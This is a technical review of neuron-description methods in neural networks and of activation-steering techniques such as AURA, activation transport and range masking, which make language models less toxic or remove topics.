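A label written from a neuron's strongest activations leaves most of its activations undescribed, and describing activation ranges requires texts already sorted by concept. Researchers have also tried using a weighted sum of concepts, a set of labels, separate labels for positive and negative activations, and descriptions based on the neuron's weights. The evidence for covering more of the range is strongest for weighted sums, though so far only in image networks. Most of the evidence for the others comes from texts that produce activations near the top of the range, and depends on scores that can be high for the wrong descriptions.

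### Scoring a description by prediction

In simulation scoring, a second model, the simulator, uses only a neuron's description to predict its activations on a text. The usual score is the correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the real activations $a_i$:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_s}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviations. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all ten times too large can still score 1. It can also sound better than it is. A correlation of 0.4 means that the predictions, even after the best rescaling, account for only 16% of the variation in the activations.

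To compute a stricter score, researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes. The score is 1 if the output doesn't change and 0 if the predictions do no better than always using the neuron's average activation. A low result on either score is hard to interpret because, as Oikarinen and Weng point out, the description or the simulator may be poor, or the neuron may have no simple description.

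A high result can mislead too. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two sanity checks on 18 scores. They took neurons with a suitable label and made the label too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs it covered, or too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over several image and language models.

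| Score | Falls when label is too narrow | Falls when label is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, random inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

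AUROC here is the probability that an input that fits the label has a higher activation than one that doesn't.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on one text in 1,000 and its label covers those texts plus an equal number of others. On a large random sample, the correlation drops from 1 to about 0.71. On a small sample that mixes random texts with those that activate the neuron most strongly, like the samples used by OpenAI and Choi and colleagues, the score usually stays at 1 because the sample is unlikely to include any of those other texts. Such a sample would miss the error in "the years 2000 and 2001" for the same reason. The website Neuronpedia, which publishes descriptions of neurons and learned features, lists a score called balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating examples. This score fell for only 54%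 of the labels that were too broad.

AUROC has the opposite weakness. If a label names only half of a rare concept, texts about the other half are counted as not fitting the label. They make up such a small share of the non-fitting texts that the AUROC score hardly changes.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They measured how well each score ranked the correct pairs of neuron and label above the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation on random inputs did best, at 0.88. Mixing in the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly lowered this to 0.66.

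### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron by a formula such as "2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski + 2.0 × sled". To predict the activation on an image $x$, they multiply each weight by the probability that the concept is present and add up the results:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i \, P(c_i \mid x)$$

The method starts with a concept matrix, which has a row for each concept and a column for each image. Each entry is the probability that the image contains the concept, taken either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. SigLIP makes it possible to use about 8,400 concepts, including thousands of ordinary nouns.

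The next step is a sparse regression. If $q$ is the list of the neuron's activations on all the training images and $P$ the concept matrix, they look for weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert P^\top w - q \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(0.99\,\lVert w \rVert_1 + 0.005\,\lVert w \rVert_2^2\right)$$

The first term measures the prediction error on every image, including those with low activations. The second pushes most weights to zero, but usually leaves too many concepts for a person to read. A greedy search shortens the list. It tries the ten concepts with the largest weights one at a time, keeps the one that improves the predictions most, and repeats this with the remaining concepts. The search stops at ten concepts, or when no addition raises the correlation by more than 0.02.

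By looking at lower activations as well as the highest ones, researchers found a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Earlier methods looked only at the highest activations and missed the dogs. A weighted sum can describe both responses by giving dogs a smaller weight than skiing.

The weights don't show whether such concepts are unrelated. For another neuron, the version with human labels combined coral reefs with digital clocks, which looks like polysemanticity. The SigLIP version, which has a larger vocabulary, gave the highest weight to "fluorescent" and also included "darkness", so the neuron may just respond to things that glow in the dark.

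Oikarinen and Weng scored the descriptions by simulation on new, randomly chosen images, so the problem with mixed samples doesn't affect their correlations. The table compares the SigLIP version with the best of the earlier methods they tested.

| Network | Correlation, best earlier method | Correlation, weighted sum | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
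| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

Some of the improvement comes from having more concepts, but probably not all of it. In the last two networks, both image transformers, the average description has fewer than two concepts and still predicts at least twice as well. Choosing a concept that fits the whole range seems to matter too.

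The improvement is somewhat smaller when the simulator is less closely related to the model that wrote the descriptions. The main test used two different SigLIP models, one to write the descriptions and one as the simulator, and they may make similar mistakes. With a simulator from another model family, the ResNet-50 correlation fell to 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the best earlier method.

Even the better descriptions leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained. When Oikarinen and Weng put the predicted activations into ResNet-50, the average score was 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best earlier method. A score of 0.07 means that the predictions removed about 7% of the error caused by replacing a neuron's activation with its average.

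The type of neuron also matters. In the last layer of ViT-B/16, the correlation was 0.35 for MLP neurons and 0.15 for hidden-state coordinates, as we would expect if only the MLP neurons have a privileged basis. One layer earlier, the gap was much smaller (0.31 and 0.26).

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco had already tried to describe the full range of activations in image networks. Their clustered compositional explanations, introduced in 2023, divide a neuron's activations into five levels and find a logical formula for each, such as "water OR river". NeuronLens instead starts from a concept and calculates its range. Oikarinen and Weng object that the five formulas contain about 15 concepts per neuron, making the full description hard to understand. A weighted sum is shorter, but it can't express a condition like "dog, but only indoors" unless that combination is on the list of concepts.

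### Sets of labels

For language models, researchers have mostly tried giving each neuron several labels. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this by grouping the texts before labelling them:

1. Run web texts of 512 tokens through the model and average the neuron's activation over each text.
2. Take 1,000 texts spread evenly between the 99th and 100th percentiles.
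3. Convert the texts into vectors that represent their meaning, and sort them into five clusters.
4. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest texts from each cluster, with the most active tokens highlighted, and ask for a label.

PRISM therefore produces several labels for the top 1% of the range and none for the rest. Averaging over 512 tokens could also hide a neuron's strong activation on a single token.

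The number of clusters is fixed, so even a neuron with a single meaning gets five labels. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar a neuron's labels are. For one neuron, nearly all of the five labels mentioned units of time. Another neuron, in GPT-2 XL, was on OpenAI's list of possibly monosemantic neurons, but its PRISM labels ranged from numbers and periods of time to personal experiences and indefinite articles. Different labels don't prove that a neuron has several meanings, because the clusters depend on the topic of the whole text. A neuron that responds to the word "a" could get separate clusters for recipes and court reports.

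To test a label, the researchers asked Gemini to write ten texts that fit it, then compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 other texts. They scored each label by AUROC, where 0.5 means the activations separate the two sets no better than chance. They also tested labels written for random sentences and labels taken from other neurons. The results below are for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

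| Labels | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

OpenAI's single labels scored 0.64. Kopf and colleagues compare this with 0.85, the score for the best of PRISM's five labels, and conclude that their descriptions are more accurate. But the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt, and even the best of five labels from the wrong neurons scored 0.65. The average PRISM label is about as good as OpenAI's. The best PRISM label still scores far higher than the best wrong label, so at least one of the five usually describes something real about the neuron.

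In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average PRISM label scored 0.52, barely above chance, and a method that gives each neuron one label scored 0.55. PRISM's labels for a single neuron were often about as different from each other as labels from unrelated neurons. The neurons could be extremely polysemantic, but mostly inaccurate labels would produce the same result.

A set of labels is meant to cover more of what the neuron does, but these scores don't measure coverage. A set of five labels could score perfectly even if most of the texts that activate the neuron fit none of them. AUROC is also one of the scores that often fail to detect labels that are too narrow.

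Kopf and colleagues tried sampling from lower parts of the activation range. Labels from the top quarter did as well as labels from the top 1%, but labels from the lowest quarter had an average AUROC of 0.53, about the same as the random controls. The researchers take this as a sign that description quality increases with activation, but the test can't fairly score labels for low activations. A correct label for texts with unusually low activations should get an AUROC *below* 0.5, because new texts that fit it should also have low activations.

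#### Refining the labels

*NeuronScope* produces sets of labels and then tries to improve them. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol". An algorithm groups similar conditions and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen condition in up to five rounds, with eight new versions per round, and a simulator scores the versions by correlation.

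The researchers tested this on selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In each layer they chose the 200 most frequently active neurons. These neurons may not be typical. Llama neurons averaged about five labels each, and those in the other two models averaged between two and three. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama.

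The main comparison is between the method with and without its rewriting step. Both use the same number of labels, so the improvement shows that rewriting helps, but not that several labels are better than one. Part of the improvement may come from trying up to 40 versions and keeping the one with the highest score.

An appendix lists some of the new labels next to Choi and colleagues' single descriptions, but doesn't score either. For one neuron, the single description is names of US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, often in connection with a university. The new labels are the word "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of any towns worldwide. These are three versions of one idea, from narrow to broad, so counting them as three meanings would exaggerate how polysemantic the neuron is.

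### Positive and negative activations

Some neurons can have strongly negative activations, which add the opposite of the neuron's usual output to the residual stream. A label for high activations leaves out this effect, so Choi and colleagues wrote separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

In newer models, even the sign is not enough. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two numbers:

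$$h = \text{Swish}(w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w^{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

Swish is a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The activation is the Swish of the gate input multiplied by a second factor, so two positive numbers or two negative ones make it positive. A gate input of 1 and a second factor of 0.74 give an activation of about 0.54, as do a gate input of −1 and a second factor of −2. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows example texts for all four combinations of signs, and finds that these combinations can have quite different functions.

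Labels for negative values also need care because of the nonlinearity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied a small model trained on simple stories with about 98% of its weights forced to zero. Before the nonlinearity, one neuron's value was usually around −2. It rose to almost 4 on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced", and fell to about −7 on "is" and "are". "Speech verbs at the top, 'is' and 'are' at the bottom" seems like a good description.

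But this model uses GELU, another smooth version of ReLU, which turns 4 into about 4, −2 into −0.05 and −7 into almost exactly 0. The neuron therefore has nearly the same activation on "is" as on an ordinary word, and later layers can hardly use the difference. We can learn almost nothing about the neuron's output from the label for the bottom of the range, which describes its input.

### Descriptions from weights

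Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also described the neuron's input weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule $f$, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

$$\text{Recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored where $f$ applies. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect and its opposite recovers at most 25%. It also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, which excludes rules like "always".

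The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers sorted the 20 most influential into five roles:

- Six raise its value on speech verbs.
- Three lower it on verbs like "thought" and "believed".
- One lowers it on "would" and "could".
- Seven respond to commas and full stops.
- Three have narrower triggers, such as the word "as".

These roles show that the neuron's low activation on "thought" is partly the result of weights that suppress it there, possibly because "thought" is so similar to "said". Activations alone don't show this. The evidence is uneven, though, since the rule for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of the effect and so failed the test.

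This approach depends heavily on the unusual training. Rules were reliable on new texts for 10% of the nonzero weights in this model and 15% in another sparse model. The figure was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose model.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed a method for ordinary models. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector $w$ by $U$, the matrix that the model uses to turn its last vector into token scores, gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens get extreme scores, the scores have high kurtosis, and these tokens often suggest what the neuron is about. Neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. In Llama-2-7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the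 same layers.

The researchers reasoned that a polysemantic neuron may be a mixture of several directions that each have high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, finds them by rotating the weight vector into a new vector $v$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the original weights. Once ROTATE has found a direction, it masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. It needs texts only for the last step, when a language model describes each direction using its top tokens and the texts that match it best.

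To test the descriptions, the researchers had a language model write 40 texts that fit each one and 40 that didn't. For 46% to 71% of the descriptions, depending on the model and layer, the neuron activated significantly more on the texts that fit. The random baseline passed this test 17% to 25% of the time, well above the 5% expected by chance at the significance threshold, so the test is fairly lenient.

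Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single directions from the neuron's weights. Its activation fell close to zero on texts that matched the removed direction and hardly changed on its other top texts. Part of this result follows from the method, because removing a unit vector $v$ changes $w \cdot x$ by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$, and they had assigned each text to the direction with the largest $v \cdot x$. The near-complete separation is still useful evidence that different directions account for different texts.

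Finally, they merged the directions into one description for positive activations and one for negative activations, and compared these with the descriptions by Choi and colleagues for 150 Llama neurons. A language model judged which description better explained why a given text activated the neuron. ROTATE's lead was clearest on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where the judge preferred its descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the layer. That supports the idea that analysing the weights reveals meanings that are missing from the very strongest texts, but the 500th strongest text is still near the top of the activation range. The judge also saw only texts on which the neuron was active, so overly broad descriptions would not have been penalised.

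### Four predictions for one neuron

The forms of description differ most clearly when a text contains two of a neuron's concepts. Suppose an MLP neuron has an average activation of 6 on texts about skiing, 2 on texts about dogs and 0 on everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.8 on each of the first two topics. NeuronLens ranges usually extend 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, so the range is 4 to 8 for skiing and 0 to 4 for dogs. Suppose also that the neuron uses ReLU and its input is −1 on most texts, but skiing adds 7 to that input and dogs add 3. What should the neuron do on a text about a dog that follows its owner down a ski slope?

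| Description | Skiing only | Dogs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 4 to 8 | 0 to 4 | Two conflicting ranges |
| Weighted sum | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| List of labels | Active | Active | Active |
| Weights | 6 | 2 | 9 |

The ranges don't give a single answer because they come from texts that each belong to one class. The list correctly predicts that the neuron will be active, but not how strongly. It would make the same prediction if the text mentioned only the dog.

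The weighted sum differs from the true value of 9 by only 1. The difference arises because the weighted sum adds up activations, which include the −1 once for each of the two concepts, while the neuron adds up its inputs before the ReLU and includes the −1 only once. The weights give the exact answer here because we know how much each concept contributes to the input. In a real model, researchers have to estimate those contributions.

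The difference also matters for editing. If we used range masking to remove skiing, an activation of 9 would fall outside the range and stay unchanged, even though the text is about skiing.

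## Do ranges and graded adjustments steer a model better?

Besides removing concepts, researchers edit activations to steer models as they run, for example to make their text less toxic or more truthful. Switching neurons off is a crude way to do this, so several groups have tried changing each neuron by an amount that depends on how well it detects the concept, or on its current activation. Scaling neurons in proportion to how well they detect a concept does far less damage than scaling the same neurons equally. Taking the current activation into account has brought smaller and less certain gains over adding a constant. Steering only within activation ranges harms the prediction of ordinary text less, but it hasn't reliably protected other concepts.

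### Ways to change an activation

As Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, point out, most steering methods replace an activation $a$ with

$$\tilde{a} = \omega a + \beta$$

Setting $\omega = \beta = 0$ turns the neuron off, and setting $\omega = 0$ with a nonzero $\beta$ holds it at a fixed value. A value of $\omega$ between 0 and 1 scales the activation down, and $\omega = 1$ with a nonzero $\beta$ shifts it by a constant.

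Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 on toxic text, and with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on other text. The edits below are all meant to make the model less toxic.

| Edit | Activation of 2 becomes | 4 becomes | 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the average on non-toxic text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Scale by 0.37 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
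| Shift by −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Scale and shift, to match non-toxic text | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last edit gives activations on toxic text both the average and the spread of those on non-toxic text. But 2 is also the average activation on non-toxic text, and every edit except the fixed value would change an activation of 2 there, even though it needs no change.

### Dampening neurons that detect toxicity

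Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, treat each neuron as a simple toxicity detector. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments through a model and recorded each neuron's highest value on each comment. Their neurons are the outputs of linear layers outside the attention blocks, before any nonlinearity. For each neuron $m$ they used AUROC to measure how well these values separate toxic comments from non-toxic ones. Their method, AURA, multiplies every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 by

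$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC}_m - 0.5) = 2(1 - \text{AUROC}_m)$$

AURA switches off a perfect detector and leaves a neuron at chance level unchanged. The neuron in the example has an AUROC of 0.81, which gives the factor of 0.37 in the table. AURA is graded across neurons but not within a neuron, since it shrinks an activation of 2 by the same proportion as an activation of 6. Because each neuron's factor is fixed, developers can build the factors into the model's weights, and the edited model runs at its usual speed.

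The best evidence for graded adjustments comes from MPT-7B. Zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity above 1,000, and so did scaling all of these neurons by one constant factor. AURA, which makes graded adjustments to the same neurons, raised perplexity by only 0.34 and cut toxicity by a factor of 1.8.

Most of these neurons are probably only slightly better than chance, so AURA hardly changes them. Grading may therefore work mainly by selecting neurons without a sharp cutoff. Halving the values of only the best detectors cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92. Halving the values of randomly chosen neurons left toxicity almost unchanged, so the ranking does identify neurons that affect toxicity.

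AURA doesn't always beat setting neurons to zero. The table shows toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence beginnings that models complete, with a classifier rating the completions. The researchers tuned how many neurons to set to zero for each model, allowing perplexity to rise by up to 2, whereas AURA needs no tuning.

| Model | Toxicity before | Zeroing | AURA | Change in perplexity, zeroing / AURA |
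|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.2 / −1.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.0 / +0.5 |
| MPT-7B | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 | +0.1 / +0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.22 | +1.9 / +2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.17 | +0.5 / +0.7 |

On Llama-2 and Mistral, tuned zeroing removed more toxicity than AURA, with a similar increase in perplexity. On Llama-2, zeroing also lowered the average score on five common-sense tests from 53% to 49%, while AURA left it unchanged. On Mistral, zeroing barely lowered the score.

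Suau and colleagues note that newer models like Mistral have gated MLP layers with the Swish function. That could matter because AURA scales values before the nonlinearity. Swish turns −4 into −0.07, but if AURA first shrinks −4 to −1, Swish turns it into −0.27, so dampening the neuron makes its output larger in magnitude. Setting the value to zero can't have this effect, because Swish turns zero into zero.

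The result also depends on the examples used to find the neurons. On Falcon-7B-instruct, instructions to avoid toxic language reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and by a factor of 2.35 when combined with AURA. AURA failed against some prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish, perhaps because the toxic comments used as examples did not represent those qualities.

*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applied the same formula to models that process both images and text, but changed only neurons whose AUROC exceeded a chosen threshold. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 45% to 4.5%. Most rates for single categories of harm are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 test questions per category. The overall drop is therefore much better established than the differences between categories.

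### Matching one distribution to another

Activation transport (AcT), the method that Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues propose, adjusts a neuron according to its current activation. It finds where the activation falls among those on source text, such as toxic comments, and replaces it with the activation at the same position on target text:

$$T(a) = Q_b\big(F_a(a)\big)$$

Here $F_a(a)$ is the fraction of source activations at or below $a$, and $Q_b$ gives the value with the same fraction of target activations below it. In the example, 6 is at the 84th percentile for toxic text, so it becomes 3, the 84th percentile for non-toxic text.

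Storing two full distributions for every neuron would take too much memory, so the researchers use a straight line instead. They sort the $n$ activations from each set, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and fit the line by least squares:

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)(b_{(i)} - m_b)}{\sum_i (a_{(i)} - m_a)^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two averages. (The paper's own formula has the target activations in the denominator, apparently by mistake.) For normal distributions, $\omega$ is the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$. A strength $\lambda$ sets how far to move each activation, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full map:

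$$\tilde{a} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,(\omega a + \beta)$$

To remove a concept, the researchers change only activations between the lowest and highest values they saw on the source text. NeuronLens also restricts its edits to a range, but these researchers do so only because the line may be unreliable outside the data used to fit it.

The results on toxicity don't show much benefit from adjusting the spread. The table compares AURA, the linear map and a "mean shift" that adds a constant, $m_b - m_a$, to every activation of a neuron.

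| Method | Gemma-2-2B, toxic continuations | Gemma-2-2B, rise in perplexity | Llama-3-8B, toxic continuations | Llama-3-8B, rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.2% | – | 5.8% | – |
| AURA | 2.1% | 0.2 | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Mean shift | 0.5% | 0.2 | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| Linear map | 0.6% | 0.8 | 1.4% | 0.5 |

The mean shift and the linear map removed much more toxicity than AURA on Gemma, but they also lowered its MMLU score by 1.5 and 1.8 points, compared with 0.1 for AURA. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the linear map beat the mean shift by 0.9 points on Gemma and 0.3 on Llama.

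The linear map's clearest advantage is that its best strength is predictable. In a test of adding concepts to generated sentences, it worked best at a strength of about 1, where 87% of sentences contained the concept. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5. An older method that also adds a constant was about as successful as the linear map, but at a strength of 5. Researchers can therefore get similar results by adding a constant if they search for the right strength.

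#### Later versions of activation transport

AcT fits each layer's maps separately, although a change in one layer affects all the later ones. LinEAS, which Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduced in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, trains all the maps together. With only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, it reduced toxic answers to a difficult set of prompts from 13.4% to 4.0% on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 7.8% for AcT. The improvement was much smaller on two Qwen models, and on DeepSeek-7B AcT did slightly better.

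LinEAS can also learn to edit only some neurons. On Qwen-7B, editing about 1% of them preserved the reduction in toxicity and did less harm to perplexity and MMLU. The researchers then combined maps for two concepts, such as "night" and "elephant". Both concepts appeared in 19% of the generated sentences, compared with 1.3% for AcT. Asking the model to include both concepts worked 17% of the time, so steering had little advantage here.

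These methods adjust each coordinate with a separate map. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) notes that such maps can stretch activations but can't rotate them, and proposes a nonlinear map for image generators. *Steering by Influence* (2026) keeps the one-dimensional maps but gives some training examples more weight than others.

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, tested whether a more flexible adjustment is better than a constant vector. He studied CHaRS, a method that sorts hidden-state vectors for toxic and non-toxic text into clusters and works out how far to move each toxic cluster. A new vector then moves by a weighted mix of these displacements, with more weight on nearby clusters. Makarov proved that

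$$\sum_i p_i D_i = m_b - m_a$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the toxic vectors in cluster $i$, $D_i$ is the cluster's displacement, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ are now the average vectors for toxic and non-toxic text. Suppose 60% of the vectors are in a cluster that should move by 1 and 40% in one that should move by 6. The average is 3, the same as the plain difference of means. If the method gives every new vector weights of roughly 60% and 40%, it moves all of them by about 3, and the clusters make no difference.

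With the standard settings, CHaRS was statistically equivalent to the mean shift in all eight of Makarov's tests of toxicity and perplexity. At high strength, a version with much more selective weights left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the plain difference vector on Gemma-2-2B, and 51% to 61% less on Granite-3.1-2B. However, a nearly constant push from the same clusters also left 14% to 30% less, so some of the improvement may come from a better direction rather than from treating each token differently.

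### Steering within activation ranges

Haider and colleagues compared range masking with vector steering on Llama-3.2-3B, using the four AG-News topics. To get a steering vector $r$ for a topic, they subtracted the average hidden-state vector on the other topics from the average on the target topic. They then changed the residual stream vector $x$ at a single layer, layer 14, in the middle of the model:

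$$\tilde{x} = x + a\,r$$

They chose $a = -2$ because it removed the target most precisely. For range masking, they used every coordinate and a narrow range, $\tau = 1$. Each cell below gives the result for the vector and then for range masking. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Target topic | Target accuracy | Other topics | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news | −3 / −95 | −16 / −19 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
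| Sport | −98 / −98 | −1 / −34 | 1.0 / 0.7 |
| Business | −100 / −91 | −35 / −29 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| Science and technology | −98 / −89 | −3 / −39 | 1.4 / 0.7 |

The vector was much more selective for sport and for science and technology, where it removed the topic almost completely and barely affected other topics. Range masking raised perplexity less on every topic, and it removed world news, which the vector did not. The figures are consistent with a test set of only 60 to 80 texts per topic, so small differences don't mean much. Some of the difference may also come from the layer rather than the method, since range masking was normally applied near the end of the model and the appendix doesn't say which layer it used here.

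Haider and colleagues conclude that world news has no clear steering direction, but their first vector probably failed because of where they measured the activations. In their next experiment, they recalculated the vectors from the last token of each text instead of the average over all tokens, and the new vector reduced accuracy on world news by 94 points.

This second experiment also tested range-gated steering, which adds the vector only to coordinates whose activations are inside the target's range:

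$$\tilde{x}_j = \begin{cases} x_j + a\,r_j & \text{if } |x_j - \mu_j| \le \tau\sigma_j \\ x_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers call this experiment preliminary. The cells show steering everywhere, then steering only within ranges.

| Target topic | Target accuracy | Other topics | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news | −94 / −90 | −3 / −1 | 3.8 / 1.2 |
| Sport | −100 / −100 | −28 / −14 | 5.7 / 1.8 |
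| Business | −100 / −100 | −23 / −33 | 2.2 / 0.9 |
| Science and technology | −100 / −100 | −44 / −56 | 4.7 / 1.3 |

Limiting the edit to ranges cut the rise in perplexity by more than half for every topic. It reduced the damage to the other topics when the target was world news or sport, but increased it when the target was business or science and technology. The average drop on the other topics was almost the same, at 24 points without ranges and 26 with them.

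As with range masking, part of the benefit for perplexity may come from the smaller edit. Subtracting $r$ once would move the average target text to the average for the other topics, so subtracting it twice moves it equally far past that average. A weaker vector might also have limited the damage without any ranges. The best test would be to lower the strength of ordinary steering until it removes the target to the same degree as range-gated steering, and then compare perplexity.

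The researchers also tried directional ablation, which removes whatever part of the hidden state points along $r$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. At layer 14 this destroyed the model. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 92 to 100 points, and perplexity rose by about 900 to 1,070. Removing one direction out of thousands shouldn't normally do this. One possible explanation is that $r$ points partly along the few coordinates with extreme values, which the model may depend on. Adding a multiple of $r$ would change those values only slightly, but projecting $r$ out could remove much of them. Subtracting the average hidden state before the projection and adding it back afterwards would help to test this.

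### Setting neurons to extreme values

A range description suggests adding a concept by setting a neuron to a typical value for that concept. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, tried extreme values instead. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits, such as extraversion, each statement measures. The experiment therefore tested how the model classifies statements, not the model's own personality.

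For each trait, they selected the 30% of MLP units that best distinguished its statements from the rest. To push the model from one trait to another, they set the new trait's units to their 99th percentile and the old trait's units to their 1st. With only about 12 statements per trait, the 99th percentile is close to the highest value they observed.

The effect was first measured with a probe in layer 16. For some traits, the probe's answer switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time. Raising the new trait's units was enough to change the probe's answer, with little spillover to a third, unintended trait. Lowering only the old trait's units mostly scattered the answers among the other traits.

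The model's own answers were harder to control. Even when the researchers changed units throughout the model, the intended trait appeared at most about half the time. When they tried to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality, they often got extraversion instead. When they changed only layer 16, where the probe's output had shifted easily, the model's answer almost never switched to the intended trait.

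The probe results are weaker evidence of control than they seem. The researchers chose units that distinguish the traits, set them to extreme values, and then applied a classifier to the same layer they had just changed. This almost guarantees a large measured effect, even if the change has no effect on later layers. Setting thousands of units to their extremes at once also creates a combination that real text would probably never produce. Setting the same units to their average for the target trait would test whether typical values steer the model better than extreme ones.

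### What predicts whether steering works

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) looked for a way to predict whether a steering vector will work. They used six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset, they took the average difference $\mu$ between activations on desired and undesired answers, and added multiples of it to the model's hidden states. They measured steerability by how steeply the model's preference for the desired answer rises as the multiple increases.

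The best predictor compares the distance between the two groups of activations with the spread inside them:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Each trace in the denominator is the sum of one group's variances over all coordinates. This signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, and still at 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or the layer. A longer difference vector raises the ratio and may also push the model further at a given strength. But length can't fully explain the correlation, because a measure that ignores it predicted steerability almost as well.

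In artificial data with a known correct direction, the ratio tended to be higher when the difference vector pointed closer to that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). This suggests that good separation matters because it makes the right direction easier to find. But the evidence from real models is only correlational, and the tests did not measure whether steering made the models' writing less fluent.

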